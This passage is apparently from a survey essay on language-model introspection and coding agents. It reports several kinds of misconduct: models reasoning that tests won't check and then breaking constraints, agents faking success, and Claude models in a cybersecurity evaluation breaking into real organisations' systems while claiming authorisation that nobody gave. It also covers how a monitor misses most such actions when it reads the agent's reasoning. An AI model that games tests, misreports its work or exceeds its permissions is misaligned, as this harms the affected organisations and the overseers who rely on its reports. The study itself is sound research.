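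A linear probe applied just before the model answered could still distinguish pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The state also affected behaviour. When Qwen2.5 32B had to choose between deleting photographs and switching on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of runs with the pain direction and in 16% to 29% with the sadness direction.

The researchers labeled the direction "pain", but it may represent something else. When Ferrara asked models to complete "I feel:", the direction made them write words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", but none of the 160 completions contained a word for physical pain. None of the five answers would have exactly matched a guilt-like state. But the lack of a matching answer can't explain why the ordinary version of Qwen2.5 32B reported no change all 17,640 times.

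Ferrara's experiment tests whether a model notices and names a state. If the state represented harm to the model, that representation would have been false, because nothing in the neutral tasks was harming the model. Ferrara didn't ask the models about this possible error.

### Which states a model can put into words

Zou and colleagues cite *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) as a study of the general question of which representations a model can put into words. The title refers to global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which some information in the brain becomes available to many processes at once, including speech. Applied to a language model, the theory implies that a state can affect what the model does without the model being able to report it, as Ferrara found with pain.

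Other experiments suggest that information about a change can be lost between a model's middle layers and its answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts into Qwen 32B during one turn of a conversation and asked the model about them in the next. As Macar and colleagues describe the results, the middle layers showed signs of detection that were suppressed in the model's answers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%.

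Training models to refuse requests may also suppress their reports. Earlier researchers had found a single direction that controls much of a model's refusal behaviour. When Macar and colleagues removed it from Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. The models may have learned to deny having thoughts, including injected ones. But Ferrara found that removing a similar trained denial from one of his models didn't make it name the pain, so a general reluctance to talk about feelings isn't the whole explanation.

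The size of an internal change matters less than whether later components can read it. Zou and colleagues compared concepts that models located well with concepts they located badly. The well-located concepts made changes in the information the gate heads read that were only 8% to 22% larger. The bigger difference was in how closely those changes matched what the heads detect, which made the heads' response 20% to 80% stronger.

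### Training models to report

A small amount of training can make models much better at these tasks. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector and added it to Gemma's activations in every run. This raised detection of concepts that were not in the training set by about 75 percentage points without adding false alarms. They think the vector mainly makes the model more willing to report what it already detects. Rivera and Africa trained a model that detected up to 95.5% of injections of new concepts and named 71.2% of them, with no false alarms.

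Such training may teach only a narrow skill. Ferrara added a small set of extra weights and trained them to report the states he injected, and the 7B and 8B models then did so without error on new tasks. But when he trained them on some states and tested them on others, they mostly reported no injected state or named a similar one from training. Singh and colleagues exclude specially trained models because training may install a mechanism for the test instead of revealing a general ability. This may also have happened with Geiping's models, which learned to report which of their experts were active.

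Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices for imaginary people, using random weights for features such as the price of a flat. The model's reports of those weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights that actually drove its choices, though the numbers had never appeared in its training text. Training on accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74 on new kinds of choice, and the improvement carried over to reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled. The study tested the model's knowledge of lasting preferences rather than its ability to detect an unusual or false state. The researchers acknowledge that the model may be recalling a stored fact about itself instead of observing a decision as it makes it.

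### From an unusual state to a false one

A model that had always believed Sydney was the capital of Australia would have nothing unusual to detect. Its weights normally produce "Sydney" in response to the question, so its activations would be the same as usual. Detectors of unfamiliar X-rays had the same weakness, because the network could misread familiar images.

Researchers could test whether a model can detect both changes to its internal state and errors in its beliefs by using facts it knows and facts it is confidently wrong about. For each fact, they would leave the activations alone, inject the true answer, or inject a false one. Before the model wrote anything else, they would ask in separate runs whether someone had altered its state and whether the answer it had in mind was true. If the model can detect only unusual states, its reply to the first question should depend on the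 injection, but its reply to the second should identify falsehoods no better than its ordinary confidence would.

A model that detects an error would still have to correct it. Rivera and Africa found that the ability to detect an injection does not go together with the ability to resist it, so a model can report the change and still act on it. Discarding an unusual state would not always help either. If a researcher had injected "Canberra" into the model that believed Sydney was Australia's capital, rejecting the injected state would bring back the error.

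## Language-model agents that act through tools

A coding agent can check some of its work by running a program it has written and reading the result, whereas the models in the injection experiments had nothing outside themselves to check their reports against. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes such an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that passes the model's commands to tools, such as a file editor or a test runner, adds the results to the model's input, and calls the model again.

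### A leap-year error

Suppose a user asks an agent for a function that takes a date and returns the next day. In the agent's first draft, February always has 28 days. One of the project's few tests checks that 29 February follows 28 February 2024. The agent runs the tests, and this one fails with a message that the function returned 1 March. The harness adds the message to the model's input, which affects everything the model writes next. The agent rewrites the function so that every fourth year has a leap day, and all the tests pass.

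If no test had covered 29 February, the first draft would have passed and the agent would have delivered it, with nothing in the run to show that the program was wrong.

The second draft is wrong too. A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so 2100 is not one.

| | Day after 28 Feb 2023 | Day after 28 Feb 2024 | Day after 28 Feb 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 March | 29 February | 1 March |
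| First draft | 1 March | 1 March (wrong) | 1 March |
| Second draft | 1 March | 29 February | 29 February (wrong) |

The repair introduced an error for 2100 that the first draft didn't have, and the existing tests can't reveal it.

The failed test also doesn't show that any internal state of the model was false. Most language models can state the leap-year rule when asked, so the model may have represented the rule correctly but not used it while writing the code, which Baker and colleagues would call misuse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a failing test can expose a symptom without identifying its cause. The test may also be wrong. If its author had typed 2023 instead of 2024, an agent that changed the code to pass the test would have added a leap day to an ordinary year.

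*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* counts an observation as external only if it originates outside the inference that produced the program. A second model call to criticise the code doesn't qualify unless that call has access to an independent observation. Tests that the agent writes itself are only partly external, because the computer determines whether they pass but the agent chooses the inputs. An agent that left leap years out of a date function may leave them out of the tests too.

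### Training on checkable outcomes

Developers can train a model to test and revise its work without showing it how. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and a program runs tests on each result. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise. Training then raises the probability of what the model wrote in attempts that scored above the group's average and lowers it for those that scored below.

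Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the date function. In four, it stops after the first draft, and one of these passes. In the other four, it runs tests and revises, and three of these pass. The average reward is 0.5, so each success counts +0.5 and each failure −0.5. The attempts that stopped early total 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, and those that included revision total 1.5 − 0.5 = +1. Training therefore makes testing and revising more likely, although nobody labeled either step as good.

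*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) explains why programming suits this kind of training. The feedback often identifies a specific condition the program violated, and developers can record the test and rerun it to check that it gives the same result.

The reward still measures only whether the tests pass. If none of them includes a leap year, the first draft earns a reward of 1 and training strengthens the mistake. Models sometimes reason about this gap explicitly. In September 2026 Anthropic reported using a classifier to find training episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, argued for disregarding it and then violated it. The classifier flagged between 1.7% and 4.1% of episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training. In 42% of the flagged episodes for Claude Mythos 5, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check. The rates didn't rise during training, which suggests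 that training was not consistently rewarding this behaviour.

*How Much Evidence Should a Coding Agent's Self-Correction Carry?* (2026) points out that a mistaken correction during a run affects one answer, but giving it too much weight in training changes the model that will produce later answers and training data. The paper therefore separates how far the test results favour a correction from how much evidence there is. A correction that passes two tests out of two and one that passes twenty out of twenty both have a perfect record. But adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to each gives estimated pass rates of 3/4 and 21/22, so the second correction can reasonably have more influence on the model.

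### How often agents recover

*Failure as a Process* (2026) examined runs of coding agents that work through a command line and found that 71% of the successful runs included recovery from at least one error. This figure leaves out failed runs, so it doesn't measure how likely an agent is to recover from an error. Agents that failed to recover stopped at once in only 18% of cases and otherwise carried on without making progress. They often responded by faking success.

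Agents do much worse with errors that nothing has pointed out. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents build software in stages, so that a fault in one stage carried over into the next. After a stage that failed hidden tests, the agents didn't notice the earlier error 94.9% of the time. Their own tests didn't help much. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, it passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, but only 24.5% of the time if it followed a failed stage. When an agent's last test failed, the agent usually dismissed the result without running the same test on the code from before the change, which would have shown whether the failure was new.

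The two papers used different tasks, so comparing their percentages doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested this more directly by having three models of different sizes repair code that broke a project's rules about how its parts should fit together, either alone or with an external checker's findings. A mid-size model with the findings repaired the code in twice as many runs as the largest model working alone, at about a fifth of the cost per run. The mid-size model also had a check that it had not simply deleted the new feature. A checker that looked only for errors would approve deleting the date function, because that would also remove the leap-year error.

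Feedback must be specific to be useful. In *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026), an agent revised its own code for ten rounds without seeing the hidden tests and settled on a wrong solution. General feedback could lead it to rewrite much of the code without making it more correct. On one task, reporting the actual error improved the result. On another, error reports worked only in some runs, while explaining the root cause worked in all five. For the date function, reporting the error would mean telling the agent that one date is wrong, while explaining the root cause would mean telling it that century years follow a different rule.

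*Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) cites work by Tyen and colleagues in which models often failed to find errors that they could correct once told the location. The paper itself studies whether an agent's evidence applies to the right version of the program. If an agent edits a date function after the tests pass, the test results apply to the earlier version of the program, not the current one.

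An agent that has gone wrong may not recover even when it is directly instructed to correct itself. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that sends a correcting prompt to coding agents in this situation. The paper attributes 37% of the failed recoveries to the agent ignoring the instructions and 11% to the agent misjudging its own state.

### Does a coding agent meet Bickhard's criterion?

On Bickhard's account, a system represents something by anticipating the outcome of an action, and it must be able to detect when the actual outcome differs. A coding agent seems to do this when it runs the tests on its second draft. If they pass, it can finish, and if they fail, it goes back to editing. No one else has to check the program against a calendar. The agent can also search for the cause of a failure more effectively than the door robot could, because it can list possible faults in words and run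 a separate command to check each one.

But a failure message can change what an agent does without contradicting anything the agent expected. Programmers often write a test before the code it checks, and run it expecting a failure. If an agent does the same, a failure is what it expected, and a pass would be the sign that something was wrong. Reinforcement learning on outcomes rewards a useful response to the message, whether or not the model predicted the message. Researchers could test whether an agent is responding to the message or to a mistaken prediction by comparing expected failures with unexpected ones. An agent that responds the same way to both is reacting only to the message. If it investigates an unexpected pass and moves on after an expected failure, its expectations are affecting what it does.

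In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue from an enactivist position that language models fail two of three conditions for autonomous agency and partly fail the third. A model is not produced by its own activity, or even directly affected by it. It doesn't generate its own norms or goals. And it isn't the origin and sustained source of its interaction with the environment, since somebody has to prompt it. They conclude that ChatGPT is a linguistic automaton, a "library-that-talks", though it can take part in tasks whose purposes come from people.

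Amiri Golilarz, Penchala and Rahimi (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Bridging the Gap*, drawing on engineering and neuroscience. They say current systems lack seven capacities, including learning after deployment, changing their own goals and monitoring themselves for error. They present no measurements, and their claim about self-monitoring is too strong, given Kumaran and colleagues' evidence that models use their internal confidence when deciding whether to answer.

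*Agentic Large Language Models* sets a lower standard for agency, defining agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt how they act. A coding agent meets this definition if adapting within a single run is enough. It is a working definition for engineers rather than a reply to enactivism, but it shows how much of agency one can describe without mentioning survival or self-generated goals.

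I don't think having goals set by someone else prevents an agent from detecting error. Bickhard's own design treats a goal as a switch, and the strategy either reaches the anticipated state or doesn't, regardless of who set the switch. Barandiaran and Almendros care about where the goal comes from because they are asking whether the standard of success belongs to the system.

Bickhard's simplest machine registers failures without learning from them, but Buckner requires a disposition to revise, which a coding agent with fixed weights has only in a limited way. It can correct the date function during a run, but unless the harness saves a note, the same weights may well produce the same first draft for the next user. Enactivists object that a model's activity doesn't affect the model. This is true of the weights, but it is less convincing about the model and harness together, because the agent's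 actions change the files and text that determine what it does next.

A harder objection to answer is that the agent has no stake in the result. A flame's heat keeps the flame burning, but the agent's computer runs equally well whether the tests pass or fail. Ending the run after ten failures wouldn't change this, since a successful agent would still do nothing to maintain itself. Developers may stop using a model that writes bad code, but that is selection by other people for the model's effects, which functional accounts treat as the source of content. On Millikan's theory, training on outcomes could give the model's internal states content, because training preserved those states for helping programs pass. On Bickhard's theory, the agent has the means to detect some of its errors but may still have no function of its own that those errors could interfere with.

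### Wrong about its own situation

An agent also needs to represent its circumstances, such as whether the system it is working on is real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which this went wrong. The company asked Claude models to break into fictional targets and retrieve a hidden piece of information, and told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and three models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

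In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had believed these systems were part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their statements. It now attributes the models' behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

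The four models did not all describe their situation in the same way.

| Model | What its reasoning said about the systems | What reliably stopped it when Anthropic replayed part of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated | An explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet |
| Internal research model | They were simulated, until it recognised a real company | A statement, inserted into its own reasoning, that the company was real |
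| Claude Opus 4.7 | They were real but part of the exercise | A note from the operator that access was forbidden |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise | Not tested |

Opus 4.7 is the clearest case. When asked during replays whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, so it did not mistake a live system for a simulated one. It also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation, but when Anthropic asked who had granted it, the model always conceded that nobody had. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to how often the model acted against the target, which it did in about 67% of replays with the evidence and 69% without it. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%. The model's false representation was apparently about permission, and its behaviour depended on that representation.

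Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. In its reasoning during the run, it treated about 1% of its tool results as evidence of this, described 72% as part of a simulation, and ignored the question for 27%. Separate instances of the model, shown the same results one at a time, judged 79% to come from real systems. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Anthropic asked those instances the question directly and gave them none of the earlier context, including the assurance that there was no internet access.

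That assurance was evidence too, even though it was false. Suppose it made a simulation 1,000 times as likely as a real network, and each later clue is twice as likely to appear on a real network as in a simulation. After one clue the odds are still 500 to 1 in favor of a simulation, so dismissing the clue is reasonable. Ten independent clues multiply to a factor of 1,024 and bring the odds to about even. An agent that weighs each clue separately against the original 1,000 to 1 will still dismiss the hundredth. Mythos 5 sometimes went further and took realistic details as proof of how elaborate the simulation was.

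It is unclear whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation, privately doubted it, or had no settled representation of the matter. Anthropic replayed the run from a point just before the model committed itself to a harmful plan, and added evidence that the systems were real. In 88% of replays, up from about 11%, the model then said that the systems might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. This suggests that its actions did not depend on its statements about a simulation. Yet a single unambiguous line stopped that course of action every time, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Tools for reading its activations found signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 points where its reasoning referred to a simulation. These tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic regards the result as inconclusive.

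The internal research model tested whether its surroundings were real and wrongly decided they were a replica of the internet. It later recognised a real company and stopped. In July, Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign about newer models. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Feedback from tools did little to correct these errors, because the commands worked. Anthropic found five places where Mythos 5 encountered evidence of a real network and noted that its next step would succeed either way. None of these steps was itself harmful, but they show why acting was a poor test of the assumption. If an agent predicts only that a command will succeed, success doesn't help it distinguish a real system from a simulated one. Similarly, 1 March is the correct answer for the day after 28 February in an ordinary year, whether or not the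 program handles leap years.

Training may also have favoured the assumption. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that concluded its surroundings were simulated was usually right. Anthropic suggests that this may bias models towards the same conclusion whenever they are uncertain. The X-ray networks had a similar fault because they relied on a mark that predicted the label only in the hospitals where they had trained.

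The model's account could also mislead an outside observer. Anthropic tested a language-model monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could see only the actions and their results. A monitor that accepts the agent's description of its situation does not independently check that description.

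The research model was the only one of the four that corrected its mistake during a run, but newer models have behaved better in tests. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that reward the model for accepting failure, and found less biased reasoning in that version. But the newer models took severely harmful actions only after saying that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in these tests. The results therefore can't establish how often they would recognise a live system.
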